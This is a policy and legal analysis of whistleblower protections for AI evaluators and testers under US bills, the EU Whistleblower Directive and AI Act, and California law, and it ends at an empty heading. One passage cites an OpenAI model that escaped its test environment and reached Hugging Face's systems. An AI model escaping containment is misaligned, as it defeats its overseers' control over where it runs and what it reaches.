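The bill protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A vulnerability is any lapse in security that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. A violation can be a breach of any federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI. It can also be a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

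The worker need only reasonably believe that the conduct fits one of these descriptions. The wrongdoer does not have to be the worker's employer, so an evaluator's employee could report a developer.

The false report in the imaginary case would probably count as a violation of law. No federal statute specifically covers false claims about a model's safety tests, but the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices, and lying to investors or to a federal agency can be a crime. A statement that broke only SB 53 would not count. Gitau and colleagues would add violations of state AI laws, because states have been regulating AI faster than Congress.

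The clause on danger matters most when a developer has broken no law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls it the bill's defining feature. Its example is the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the escape and warned the government. Unlike SB 53, the bill sets no minimum number of deaths.

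Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they say have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. Under that wording, a worker would have to establish both a danger and an inadequate response to it. "Appropriate" has no settled legal meaning, and an employer could cite almost any response, however cosmetic, as evidence that the worker had no protection. Gitau and colleagues expect courts to need years to resolve the question.

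The burden may be lighter than they suggest, because a worker needs only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. But outside testers are poorly placed to form that belief, because they see how a model behaved in their own test and may never learn what the developer did afterward. If the developer had added a safeguard without telling them, their employer could argue that they were guessing. This matters less in the imaginary case, since publishing a false result is clearly not an appropriate response.

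The qualification keeps a developer's staff from treating the discovery of a dangerous ability in an unreleased model as misconduct in itself. A developer that finds such an ability and holds back the release has behaved as it should. Still, an unnecessary report does little harm if it goes only to officials.

To be protected, a tester who reports that a model can help build a weapon would have to believe that someone broke the law or ignored a warning. A tester who reports a security problem, such as a way for outsiders to steal the model's weights, would not.

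In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin points out that the bill also omits a company's breach of its own safety rules. Her example is OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024, which employees described to the press. The bill would cover such a breach only if it also violated federal law or amounted to a failure to respond properly to a substantial danger.

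### Recipients, deadlines and remedies

Under S. 1792, workers could report to the attorney general, an "appropriate regulatory official", a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the agency to be federal, but the bill does not, so a state attorney general's office might count. Protection for a report to CAISI would be as doubtful as it is under section 806.

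A worker can report internally to a supervisor, or to someone else working for the employer who the worker reasonably believes can investigate or address the problem. The freelance tester could therefore email the developer's head of safety, because the developer pays the tester. The nonprofit researcher could not safely do the same, because the researcher's employer is the nonprofit.

The bill does not protect disclosures to the press or the public. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting them if official channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious. They call this unprecedented in the United States, although federal employees already have some protection when they go public.

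As under section 806, a worker who suffers retaliation would first have to complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department made no final decision within 180 days. Either side could then ask for a jury. The burden of proof is the one Ganz and Koch recommend. A worker who won would get reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs.

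A worker must complain to the Labor Department before suing. The bill sets no deadline of its own for that complaint, but it adopts the procedures of the aviation whistleblower law, which allow 90 days. The lawsuit can come as late as six years after the retaliation. A freelance tester who spent six months waiting to see whether the developer would offer more work could miss the 90-day deadline and lose the claim.

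Gitau and colleagues doubt that paying compensation would deter a large company. They propose civil penalties of up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue per violation, or up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. They also propose prison terms for individuals who deliberately retaliate, and a rule that courts presume a punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

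The proposed presumption could have affected a recent dispute at OpenAI. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Under the proposal, if her objection had been a protected report and the dismissal had come within 90 days, OpenAI would have had to prove its explanation.

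### Who pays the witness

The bill protects a "covered individual", which includes current and former employees and independent contractors. It forbids retaliation by an "employer", meaning any person engaged in commerce who "pays any compensation to a covered individual" for work the individual provides to that person. congress.wiki's copy of the House bill has the same definition.

The freelance tester clearly qualifies because the developer pays the tester. The bill would bar the developer from canceling the contract in retaliation for the tester telling a member of Congress about the failed test. The tester's claim would be weaker if the contract had expired and the developer offered no more work. The bill covers former contractors and forbids blacklisting, but it does not expressly require a company to consider them for a new contract.

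Who counts as the employer could depend on how the tester is paid. If a staffing agency pays the tester, the agency is the employer. If the tester works through a one-person company, the developer might argue that it paid the company, not an individual. "Any compensation" might include free use of a developer's models, so an academic who personally received such access in exchange for testing could argue that the developer was an employer.

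The nonprofit pays the researcher's salary, so it is the researcher's employer. The definition does not exclude nonprofits, and testing a commercial product almost certainly affects commerce. If the nonprofit fired the researcher for reporting the developer's false statement, the researcher could claim reinstatement and double back pay. This would improve considerably on section 806, which would require the researcher to prove that the nonprofit was a contractor of a listed developer.

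The developer, however, does not pay the researcher. Even if the access agreement included a fee, the nonprofit would receive it. Gitau and colleagues identified this gap.

On a more generous, literal reading, the bill could stop a developer from warning other companies about the researcher or pressing the nonprofit to fire them. The bill forbids an "employer" from blacklisting or discharging "a covered individual", directly or indirectly. The developer is an employer because it pays its own staff, and the researcher is a covered individual because they are somebody's employee.

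A court would probably reject this reading. The definition of an employer links the payment to work done for the payer, and the clause on internal reports refers to "the employer of the covered individual". Both suggest that the employer and the covered individual must have a working relationship. The Supreme Court read similar words in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that way in *Lawson*.

The nonprofit itself would have no rights under the bill. It could be an independent contractor in the everyday sense, but the bill protects individuals, a word courts normally take to mean human beings.

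### The July 2026 proposals on evaluators

Gitau and colleagues wrote their proposals for the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. The proposals would protect any "person", including an organization, to whom an employer has given access to a nonpublic AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. They would also expand the definition of an employer to match, so a developer could be liable to people it does not pay.

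With these changes, the researcher could sue the developer for blacklisting, and the nonprofit could sue if the developer ended the nonprofit's access because of a report. Either could go directly to federal court if a complaint to the Labor Department did not suit the case.

The nonprofit would still find its claim hard to win. A developer that declines to sign another access agreement can give many innocent reasons, such as cost or a tight release schedule. The bill's remedies are also designed for people who have lost a job. A court could order the developer to restore access as an "appropriate remedy", but it might hesitate to make a company share an unreleased model.

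The proposed wording is too broad in covering people who have access under a written agreement, because many of them are not testers, including business customers trying a model before its release and investors examining the company. Congress could limit the clause to people who have access for testing or auditing. The new definition of an employer may be too narrow, because it depends on the person's "work for the developer", and a developer could argue that an independent evaluator works for the public.

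Gitau and colleagues cite two precedents, 41 U.S.C. 4712, which protects whistleblowers who work for federal contractors, and the history of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. By their account, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Grassley was one of two senators who objected, and Congress extended the act to subsidiaries in 2010.

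These precedents support part of the proposal, because in them Congress repeatedly protected people who work one step away from the organization it was mainly concerned about. But they mostly give workers rights against their own employers, which S. 1792 already does for evaluators' staff. A right to sue a company that neither employs nor pays the worker would go further.

### Why a non-waiver clause may act too late

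Under S. 1792, no contract, policy or condition of work could waive or alter the rights in the bill, and no agreement could force a worker into arbitration or mediation before seeking relief. If the freelance tester reported the false result and the developer retaliated, the developer could not use the tester's confidentiality agreement to defeat a retaliation claim.

Gitau and colleagues object that this helps only people who have already reported something and are prepared to fight about it. Someone who believes a broad promise of silence is binding may never report, even if no court would enforce it. Resisting such an agreement can also be expensive. Sayidali and colleagues report that Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement.

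A proposed anti-impediment rule, modeled on SEC Rule 21F-17, would bar employers from imposing, maintaining, enforcing or threatening to enforce an agreement that a person could reasonably understand as restricting protected reports.

For evaluators, the effect would depend on how the law defines an employer. If Congress added the rule but kept the present definition, a nonprofit could not silence its own staff, but its agreement with the developer would still apply. If Congress also adopted the wider definition, the developer could be breaking the law by requiring the nonprofit to keep its staff silent. The nonprofit, as a protected "person", could then go to the authorities itself.

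### The case for a narrower law

The sponsors presented the bill as an answer to a problem among companies' own staff. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), an announcement from Sen. Chris Coons's office, says that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage current and former employees from going to the government. In it, Coons complains that technology companies know much more about their products' risks than "regulators, independent researchers, and the public". That is true of most independent researchers but less true of evaluators who test unreleased models. The announcement gives no reason for leaving evaluators out, so the omission may not have been deliberate.

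Industry groups argued for limits more directly in California, and their concern about trade secrets has some merit for evaluators. One nonprofit may test models from several competitors, so a single employee could know secrets from all of them.

S. 1792 also raises a security concern. Under the bill, the possible theft of advanced AI is serious enough to report. But the bill would protect a tester who sent sensitive material to any member of Congress, and a congressional office may be a poor place to keep the transcript of a biological weapons test that a model failed.

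The bill already has some safeguards against these risks. It protects only a "lawful act", so it would not excuse someone who stole files or illegally revealed classified information, and it does not protect publication. Congress could address the remaining security concern by naming a secure recipient for dangerous technical details, which would be more precise than excluding the people who run the tests.

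In Coons's announcement, Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, who had defended limits on who was protected in California, endorsed the federal bill on the grounds that engineers and researchers "closest to these systems" are the first to notice dangers. That reasoning undermines the case for excluding evaluators, who can be just as close to the systems.

### The amendment to the defense bill

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons filed a version of their proposal as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy bill that Congress passes almost every year. Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment, S. Amdt. 6115, as nearly identical to S. 1792 and as the proposal's best chance of a vote. S. 1792 already covers independent contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors. If the amendment keeps S. 1792's definition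 of an employer, it would help the freelance tester but leave the nonprofit researcher without a claim against the developer.

The amendment was one of more than 370 that senators filed on June 24, according to the Congressional Record. It was "ordered to lie on the table", which means the Senate could take it up later but had not yet done so.

### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte is also a lead sponsor, with Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, of a much larger proposal, the Great American AI Act. They released a 269-page draft on June 4, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

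According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the draft would bar AI companies from retaliating against employees or independent contractors for lawfully reporting a violation of federal AI law. The remedies are similar to those in S. 1792. The summary does not mention protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

The draft would, however, add federal AI requirements that developers could violate. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. Frontier developers would also have to publish their risk assessments when they release a new model. The false report in the imaginary case would probably violate these rules. A large developer that ignored its own framework would also break the law, which would largely answer Luskin's objection to S. 1792. The whistleblower protection might still not cover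 reports of a danger that the framework had not anticipated.

Large developers would also have to hire auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organizations. CAISI would license the auditors and receive their reports. The auditors could also refer violations to the US attorney general or to participating state attorneys general. An auditor would therefore have its own lawful way to report a developer, which the nonprofit in the imaginary case lacks.

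An individual auditor's position is less secure. Suppose an auditing firm decided not to refer a violation because it feared losing the developer's business, and one of its employees reported the violation anyway. Trahan's summary describes protection from retaliation by "AI companies", and it is unclear whether that term includes auditing firms. The draft would also give auditors immunity from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited, which is different from immunity for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

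For three years after enactment, the draft would preempt state and local laws that specifically target the development of AI models. It would leave in place laws of general applicability, common law remedies and laws on AI's use or deployment. The draft would probably preempt SB 53's transparency rules. It might also preempt SB 53's whistleblower provisions, because they apply only to frontier developers, although California could argue that they regulate employment. If the state lost that argument, a developer's safety staff could lose the right to report a catastrophic danger that involved no violation of law.

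The nonprofit researcher relies mainly on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which should survive preemption because it applies to all employers. The researcher might no longer be able to cite SB 53's ban on false statements, but section 1102.5 also covers reports of federal violations, so the researcher could report a breach of the new federal transparency rules instead. S. 1792 has no preemption clause, so it would add to existing state protections.

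In the table, the column for the Great American AI Act follows Trahan's summary.

| Question | S. 1792 | S. 1792 with the July proposals | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the freelance tester sue the developer? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can the nonprofit researcher sue the nonprofit? | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Can the nonprofit researcher sue the developer? | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
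| Does the nonprofit have rights of its own? | No | Yes | Only a power to refer violations, if it is a licensed auditor |
| Can people report a danger that breaks no law? | Yes, if the response to it seems inadequate | Yes | Apparently not |
| What happens to state AI laws? | No change | No change, and people can report violations of them | Preemption of some for three years |

### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

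S. 1792 was still in the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) shows the House bill in the Committee on Education and Workforce, with no action since its introduction. There is no sign that either bill has moved since. The proposal has support from both parties but has not received a committee vote.

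The defense bill was still pending in early December, and much of the argument over its AI provisions was about computer chips. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress on November 17 to avoid harming the AI chip industry. Lawmakers were still considering stricter chip controls on December 3, according to *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, 2026). There is no public sign that either chamber has adopted Grassley's amendment.

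The Great American AI Act was still a draft in August. Its sponsors wanted comments before formally introducing it, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. The law firm ArentFox Schiff wrote in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* that many observers thought the draft unlikely to get through committee or the House. Trahan had already drawn considerable criticism over preemption, so the draft's whistleblower terms could fail because of a dispute over state power.

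The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. S. 1792, H.R. 3460 and S. 4631 (the bill on government contractors) will lapse if Congress has not passed them by then, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

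## The EU Whistleblower Directive and the AI Act, 2019 to August 2026

The proposal that Congress protect evaluators as organizations has a precedent in Europe. The Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), protects people who report breaches of EU law and extends some of that protection to the organizations they work for. Since August 2, 2026, it has also applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

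The EU Whistleblower Directive required member states to implement it in national law by December 2021. It sets minimum standards, so a country may give whistleblowers more protection but not less. A whistleblower usually sues under the national law, which courts interpret in light of the Directive.

### Staff, freelancers and volunteers

Article 4 covers people in the private or public sector who learned of a breach "in a work-related context". National laws must include at least:

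- workers, including civil servants;
- self-employed people;
- shareholders, board members, volunteers and trainees;
- people who work under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers.

The same protection covers former workers and people who learn of a breach during recruitment or contract negotiations. An evaluator's employee who sees an alarming result while negotiating an access agreement could therefore qualify even if the parties never sign it.

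The nonprofit researcher qualifies as a worker even without working for the developer. Under Article 5, the breach can occur where the whistleblower works or at any other organization they have dealt with through their job. A court would therefore not have to decide whether an unpaid access agreement makes the nonprofit a contractor, the question that makes a claim under section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act so uncertain.

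The European Union explained this breadth in the Directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the articles. Protection should apply regardless of pay or nationality. It exists because whistleblowers depend on someone else for their work, so it does not cover ordinary citizens who witness a breach. A developer might argue that a researcher at an independent evaluator is closer to a bystander. The researcher could answer that they learned of the false report through their work, and that the developer could end that work by withdrawing access to the model.

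To be protected, whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and that the Directive covers it. An honest mistake does not remove protection, and their motives are irrelevant. The Directive also largely avoids the problem of duty speech, because it defines a whistleblower as someone who learned of a breach through their work. The recitals mention people whose job requires them to report to the authorities.

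### Protection for the evaluator itself

Article 4(4) extends the measures against retaliation, "where relevant", to people who help a whistleblower make a report and to colleagues and relatives who could face retaliation at work because of it. It also extends them to legal entities that the whistleblower owns, works for or is otherwise connected with through work, such as the nonprofit in the imaginary case.

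Article 19 forbids "any form of retaliation" against anyone covered by Article 4. Its fifteen examples include some that only an employer can carry out, such as demotion, and some that one organization can inflict on another, such as loss of business or early termination of a contract for goods or services. If the developer canceled the access agreement because the researcher had reported the false result, the nonprofit could argue that the developer had retaliated against it.

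This argument should hold even without a fee. Under the recitals, retaliation against an entity includes boycotting it or refusing to provide it with services. Ending the arrangement could therefore be retaliation whether the nonprofit describes it as a testing service for the developer or as model access provided by the developer.

| What the developer does | Who is harmed | How the Directive treats it |
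|---|---|---|
| Cancels the freelance tester's contract | Tester | Article 19 lists it |
| Ends the nonprofit's access early | Nonprofit | Article 19 lists ending a contract for services, and Article 4(4) covers the nonprofit |
| Declines to sign another access agreement | Nonprofit | Not listed, but the general ban and the recital on refusing services may cover it |
| Presses the nonprofit to dismiss the researcher | Researcher | Article 19 lists dismissal, and the recitals include retaliation that a customer encourages |
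| Brings a baseless lawsuit over the report | Researcher or nonprofit | Article 23 requires penalties for vexatious proceedings |

Under the Directive, only a human being can be a "reporting person", and a nonprofit evaluator's rights depend on its connection with one. If the nonprofit sends a report only in its own name, it may have no protection. It would be safer for an employee to make the report personally, even if the nonprofit's director supports it.

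Proving retaliation may also be harder for the nonprofit than for the researcher. If a whistleblower shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation, and whoever caused the harm must show "duly justified grounds" for it. But Article 21(5) refers to harm suffered by "the reporting person", so a developer could argue that the presumption does not apply to a nonprofit suing over its own loss of access.

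The Directive's remedies suit evaluators better than those in American employment statutes. National law must provide full compensation and, where appropriate, temporary relief during the case. The recitals also mention restoring a canceled contract. A court could therefore order a developer to restore access, although it might hesitate if the original agreement was about to expire.

### Confidentiality and trade secrets

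Article 21(2) of the Directive overrides confidentiality agreements. Someone who makes a report under the Directive has not breached "any restriction on disclosure of information" and incurs no liability for the report, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe that disclosing the information was necessary to reveal a breach.

This rule is broader than the American trade secret immunity, which does not mention claims for breach of contract. If the freelance tester sent the failed test result to the authorities, the developer could not enforce the confidentiality agreement against the tester for that disclosure. The tester would not be protected for including unrelated details of how the developer trains its models.

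Article 21(7) lets people who meet the Directive's conditions rely on their report to have lawsuits against them dismissed, including those over breach of secrecy, defamation, copyright and trade secrets. Under the recitals, the party suing must prove that the conditions were not met. The article also makes disclosures of trade secrets that meet the conditions lawful under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, which permits disclosures that other EU law allows. Authorities that receive trade secrets may use or disclose them only as needed to follow up the report.

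Article 21(7) may also protect the nonprofit if the researcher's report breaks the nonprofit's own promise to the developer. It protects "persons referred to in Article 4", who include the legal entity a whistleblower works for. If the developer sued the nonprofit because the report breached the access agreement, the nonprofit could ask the court to dismiss the case. The developer would point out that the recital on confidentiality agreements discusses only individuals' obligations. The nonprofit has the better argument because the article itself is broader, but no court is known to have decided the point for an AI evaluator.

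Under Article 24, no agreement, policy or condition of employment can waive or limit rights under the Directive, and this includes arbitration clauses signed before the dispute. Article 23 is close to an anti-impediment rule because it requires countries to penalize anyone who hinders or tries to hinder reporting. National law determines whether merely including an overbroad promise of silence in a contract is an offense.

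The Directive's recitals would protect a whistleblower who gathered evidence by copying documents in breach of contract or by looking at files they did not normally use. But someone who commits a separate crime to get the information, such as hacking, can still face prosecution.

The Directive does not affect laws on classified information, which could matter to evaluators who test a model's knowledge of nuclear or biological weapons. It also preserves the confidentiality of communications between lawyers and their clients. It therefore does not protect disclosure of a developer's legal advice about whether to publish a failed test, but the test result itself probably does not become legal advice just because someone emailed it to a lawyer.

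### Internal reports, authorities and the public

Organizations with at least 50 workers must provide an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months after that. They must open the channel to their own workers and may open it to outsiders. If the developer has opened its channel to evaluators' staff, the nonprofit researcher can safely use it. An email to the head of safety is less certain to be protected, because the Directive defines internal reporting as communication "within a legal entity".

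Many evaluators are too small to have a formal internal reporting channel. Their staff, like everyone else the Directive protects, can report directly to a public authority. Countries must encourage people to report internally first where that would be effective and carries no risk of retaliation, but they cannot make it a condition of protection. An authority that receives a report outside its powers must forward it to the right one and tell the whistleblower. The authority handling the report normally has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases.

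Article 15 also protects public disclosures, which none of the American laws for private workers described so far does. Someone can go public if they have already reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action in time. They can do so immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that:

- the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because it could cause irreversible damage; or
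- an official report would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, perhaps because someone might destroy the evidence or the authority is involved in the breach.

The first exception could apply to the imaginary case, because waiting three months for feedback would be pointless if the developer planned to release the model within days. The researcher would have a good argument for disclosing publicly that the model had failed, but publishing the transcript would be hard to defend, since the public does not need weapons instructions to learn that the developer's report is false.

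The recitals also list elected officials and civil society organizations as possible recipients of a public disclosure. A letter to a member of a national parliament may therefore have to meet the conditions in Article 15, while the American laws often treat members of Congress as ordinary recipients.

### How the AI Act came within the Directive

The Directive protects only reports about breaches in the areas of EU law it lists, including product safety, public health, consumer protection, privacy and network security. An annex names the relevant legislation. A breach can be an unlawful act or one that complies with the rules but defeats their purpose. The Directive also covers reports about breaches that are very likely to occur and about attempts to conceal breaches.

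The AI Act became law in 2024. Its Article 87, a single sentence, applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the act and to the people who make them. Like much of the act, the article took effect on August 2, 2026.

Late amendments to the AI Act left that date unchanged. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), six days before Article 87 was due to apply. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no change to Article 87 or its starting date.

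Frontier models fall under the act's rules for general-purpose AI. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must evaluate the models, assess and mitigate that risk, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological incidents and loss of control among the risks that developers must address.

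In the imaginary case, the developer would therefore probably breach the AI Act if it released the model without dealing with the danger found in the failed test. The Directive covers attempts to conceal a breach, so it could then cover the false report, even though the AI Act has no general ban on false public statements about safety. If the developer gave the same false result to the Commission in response to a formal request, it could be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

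### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European Commission's AI Office launched a whistleblower tool on November 24, 2025, more than eight months before Article 87 took effect. It is open to people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models, or of AI systems that the office supervises. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) mentions employees, contractors, shareholders and managers. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) reads the eligibility rules to include anyone who got the information through their work, which would cover the nonprofit researcher.

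A whistleblower can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. A secure inbox lets the European Commission's staff ask questions without learning who sent the report. According to Pingen, the office confirms receipt within seven working days, decides within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances.

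Three designated staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). AIWI called these commitments promising but could not verify how they worked in practice. AIWI had also given the Commission limited advice on the tool's policies, so it was not a fully independent reviewer.

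Anonymity may protect an evaluator's employees less than a developer's. Hundreds of people at a large developer could have seen a result, but an evaluator may assign only a few researchers to an unreleased model. If a report describes a particular test, the developer might work out who sent it even if the AI Office leaks nothing.

When the Commission launched its whistleblower tool for the AI Act, confidentiality was the main safeguard. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning that people who broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the Act had no legal protection from retaliation by their employer. AIWI disagreed in part, arguing that the Directive already covered the Act because it was a product safety law. The disagreement still matters to anyone who suffered retaliation for using the tool before August 2026.

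Since then, someone who uses the tool has had the same rights as someone who reports to a national authority, because Article 6(4) of the Directive also covers reports to EU bodies. The AI Office is also a better recipient for a report about a frontier model, because only the Commission enforces the act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, examine a model and ask a developer to restrict or withdraw it. But the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the Commission prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue" with the developer. Such a dialogue might not finish before an imminent release.

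The nonprofit itself cannot be a whistleblower, but organizations can use the AI Office's separate complaint tool. The Commission describes that tool as covering AI systems, such as chatbots, rather than the models underneath them. A nonprofit's complaint about an unreleased model it tested might therefore be outside the tool's scope.

### Dangers outside the Directive

The Directive has no general clause protecting reports of danger. A tester might believe that a release is reckless even though the developer tested the model honestly, gave the AI Office the results and added reasonable safeguards. The Directive would protect that tester only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the developer was breaching EU law. British law could protect a report of the danger itself.

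The AI Act's duty to mitigate systemic risks makes this gap smaller for frontier models than it first appears. A tester who thinks the safeguards are inadequate can often describe the problem as a failure to mitigate a risk. The act has several exceptions, however:

- It does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. A report about an unreleased model should therefore explain why a breach is very likely after release.
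- It excludes models made solely for scientific research, and AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.
- Developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

A model that a developer uses only inside the company is a harder case. In their guide to the Directive for AI whistleblowers, Santeri Koivula of the Future of Life Institute and Karl Koch, the founder of AIWI, consider it unclear whether risks that arise only from internal use would qualify. Evaluators increasingly study such use, so their staff may learn of serious dangers that they cannot confidently call breaches.

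National laws add to the uncertainty. Every member state had adopted a whistleblower law by July 2025, according to Koivula and Koch, but a 2024 Commission review had found that several needed improvement, including in their protection against retaliation. The laws also differ significantly, according to Ius Laboris' *How now for the EU Whistleblowing Directive*. Only some countries accept anonymous reports, and the conditions for going public vary.

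Some countries may also have to amend their whistleblower statutes to cover the AI Act. Germany's draft law implementing the act included such an amendment. Anyone relying on German law should check whether the final version, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), kept it.

If a country has failed to update its law, a whistleblower's rights depend on whom they are suing. EU law generally lets people enforce a sufficiently clear directive against the state but not against a private company. A scientist at a public institute could therefore rely on the Directive itself. A researcher suing a developer could argue that Article 87 is different because it is part of a regulation, which applies directly to everyone, but no court is known to have accepted this.

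### Which country's law applies

The Directive protects non-EU citizens but does not specify how far its protection reaches abroad. AIWI wrote that people are protected if EU law governs their contracts, and that someone in California could use the tool without gaining EU protection from retaliation. Koivula and Koch give a similar rule but add that a person based in the EU under a non-EU contract is also covered. Their wording is inconsistent, but their conclusion about people working in the EU is probably right.

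For employees, the EU's Rome I Regulation on contracts mainly determines which country's law applies. An employer and employee can choose California law, but the employee still keeps the mandatory protections of the country where they usually work. A researcher in Berlin would therefore normally be protected by German whistleblower law.

Freelancers have no equally clear rule, but an older case helps them. In *Ingmar GB v Eaton Leonard Technologies* (2000), a Californian company ended its contract with a self-employed commercial agent in Britain, then a member state. California law governed the contract, but the EU's Court of Justice held that EU rules on compensating commercial agents still applied because the agent worked in the EU. A freelance tester working in the EU could argue that the Whistleblower Directive also applies when a contract chooses foreign law, especially since no contract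 can waive the directive's rights.

Location can also work against a whistleblower. In 2017 the same court allowed Belgium to deny those protections to an agent who worked in Turkey for a Belgian company. By analogy, a tester in California may get little protection from a contract with a developer's Irish subsidiary unless the contract specifies Irish law and the Irish statute covers work abroad.

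The country where the developer sues also matters. An access agreement may require the parties to bring disputes in California. The Directive would not bind a California court, which might enforce a confidentiality promise that a European court would not. A European nonprofit should therefore ask for an explicit exception for reports to the authorities, even if it thinks EU law already provides one.

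### The three witnesses in the EU

If the nonprofit researcher works in the EU, they can send the evidence to the AI Office and describe it as showing a failure to mitigate a systemic risk and an attempt to conceal that failure. They would have a strong claim against the nonprofit if it fired them, and a plausible one against the developer if it blacklisted them, because Article 19's ban on retaliation is not limited to employers. If the developer ended the nonprofit's access, the nonprofit could bring its own claim.

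The freelance tester's position is similar if the law of an EU country governs the dispute. The Directive lists cancelling the tester's contract as a form of retaliation, and the developer would have to prove that it had a legitimate reason. If the tester worked through a one-person company, Article 4(4) would cover the company as an entity that the whistleblower owns. The main difficulty would arise if the developer let the contract expire and offered no more work. The Directive mentions non-renewal only for temporary employment contracts, so the tester would have to rely on the general ban on retaliation or on "loss of business".

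The Directive protects a government scientist at a national institute in the EU as a civil servant, unless the information is classified. If the scientist reported a developer and the developer then stopped cooperating with the institute, the institute might have a claim under Article 4(4), which covers entities that a reporting person works for, though it is unclear whether the article applies to public bodies. Officials at the AI Office have separate staff rules. A developer would find it harder to punish the office by withholding a model, because the Commission can demand access for an evaluation, including one by outside experts, and fine a developer that refuses.

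None of this applies to staff at the UK's AI Security Institute or at private evaluators in London, who rely on British law because the UK has left the EU.

### The same witnesses in the United States

The nonprofit researcher in California can use the AI Office's tool, but the report might not be protected by any law. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code covers violations of state and federal law, not EU law. The false statement probably violates SB 53 too, but a court might not treat an EU body as the kind of government agency the section covers.

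Trade secret law makes the report riskier still, because the US federal immunity does not cover disclosures to EU officials. A researcher who sent technical documents to the AI Office could face a suit that they would have avoided by sending the same documents to California's attorney general.

A US whistleblower would therefore be safer reporting to an American authority first and consulting a lawyer before contacting the AI Office. AIWI notes that the whistleblower may also qualify for protection through the Securities and Exchange Commission if the developer misled its shareholders, but this requires a separate report. Contacting the AI Office does not automatically end that protection.

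The freelance tester in the United States faces the same trade secret risk and has also promised confidentiality directly to the developer. They may have a better case if they did the work in Europe or if an EU country's law governs the contract. Otherwise, they would depend mainly on anonymity.

The scientist at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most to lose by reporting to the AI Office. The Office's invitation to report does not give the scientist the legal authority the Trade Secrets Act requires, so sending it a developer's confidential information would risk prosecution. Reporting to the Commerce Department's inspector general remains safer.

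## California's laws for AI auditors, September 2026

A year after California's legislature dropped evaluators' staff from SB 53, it passed two bills about the organizations that employ them, and Governor Newsom signed both on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and forbids registered auditors from silencing or punishing employees who report the auditor's own misconduct. SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations".

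### What survived from the 2025 bill

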